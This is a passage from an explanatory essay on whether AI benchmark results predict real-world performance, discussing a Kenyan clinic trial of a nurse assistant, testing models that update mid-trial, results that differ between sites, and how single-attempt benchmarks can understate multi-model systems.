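The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires evaluations of the most powerful models to demonstrate external validity, according to the International Network. None of these rules sets a maximum gap between test results and performance in use.

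### Models that change before the trial ends

Critics often object that AI develops too quickly for the later steps. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe one point in time. If every trial has this problem, a developer might argue that benchmarks are the only evidence available in time to use.

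Staged testing partly answers this objection. Every new version of the clinics' assistant can go through the desk checks within days. These checks would stop a version that starts missing emergencies in written cases before it reached a patient. Versions that pass can go to a few nurses under supervision, and only then to everyone.

The trial can also allow updates. The clinics would compare nurses who have the assistant with nurses who don't, while the company improves the model as it normally would. The trial would then measure the effect of a regularly updated assistant, which is what the clinics would be paying for. The comparison has to use patients from the same weeks, or a seasonal change in illness could look like the effect of an update.

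This design gives less information about any single version. If a trial with 10,800 patients per group covers three versions equally, the comparison for each version has 3,600 patients per group, which gives only about a 37% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The clinics might learn that the assistant helped on average without learning whether the latest version is better than the first. The average could also hide a serious fault in one version, so the trial needs safety checks after every update.

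Regulators can approve planned updates in advance. Since 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices agree on some future changes with the FDA, then make those changes to approved software without a new application each time.

Some results of an old trial also remain useful. If nurses ignored half of the assistant's urgent warnings because they appeared too late in the call, a more accurate model won't solve that problem. Evaluators can't use the old trial to predict how much nurses would trust better advice, but they can use it to identify what to fix before the next trial.

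### Results that differ from place to place

Another objection is that there may be no single "real-world performance" for a test to predict. Suppose three clinic networks try the same assistant. In the first, new nurses follow most of the assistant's advice, and treatment fails for fewer patients. In the second, experienced nurses already make the decisions it would suggest, so nothing changes. In the third, the nurses are too busy to read the advice, so its quality has little effect on treatment.

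Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial in one private network of urban clinics. They similarly warn that the result may not hold in rural or public clinics, and suggest that the tool might help more in places with fewer resources.

In the invented example, "the assistant works" and "the assistant doesn't work" would both be poor summaries. An average of the three results would be little better, because it might not describe any of the networks.

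These differences strengthen the case for field trials, since the assistant would get the same benchmark score in all three networks. A fourth network deciding whether to buy the assistant can look for the trial whose conditions were most like its own. If its nurses are as busy as those in the third network, it could first check whether they would read the advice. If trials include several sites and record how people used the system, later evaluators can start to explain why results differ.

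### Tests that understate a system

Benchmarks can also understate how well AI would perform in use. Most give one model one attempt at each question, while a real system can send different questions to different models or try several times. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by testing 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Always choosing the best model for each question would cut the error rate by an average of 54% compared with each benchmark's best single model. With ten attempts from every model and a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer, the reduction would be 82%.

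These percentages make the gain look larger than it is because they average the relative reduction in errors on each benchmark, so an easy benchmark with few errors left counts as much as a hard one. On a Python programming test, a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test of agents, a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as only a 14% reduction. Average accuracy across the 16 benchmarks was 82.4% for the best single models, 88.8% with the ideal choice of model and 95.2% with ten attempts and the perfect judge.

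Fowler and colleagues state openly that they assume a judge that is free and never wrong, which is also a very strong assumption. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four answer options, such a judge reached 100% by choosing from a single attempt by each of the 21 models. But a judge that can always pick the right option could answer the questions without the models. Running every model ten times also cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model, although the researchers expect cleverer methods to be cheaper. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

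Still, the objection is correct that a test of one model on one attempt can underestimate a larger system. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 60% of the time would produce at least one good answer in three independent attempts 94% of the time. A user who can always recognise the good answer gets the full benefit, while one who picks at random stays at 60%. Programmers are closer to getting the full benefit because they can run tests on each attempt, but maintainers reject many patches that pass tests. A patient with three different explanations for a headache is closer to picking at random. Evaluators should therefore test the complete system, with the number of attempts and the selection method that people will use in practice.

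The chance of at least one failure can also grow with repeated use. If an agent completes a daily task correctly 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it has only a 59% chance of completing a five-day week without a mistake. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers NIST to the researchers' own work on the reliability of agents. Fowler and colleagues found that models differed considerably in how consistently they solved or failed the same question, and that consistency was not significantly correlated with accuracy. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model with the highest score is also the most dependable.
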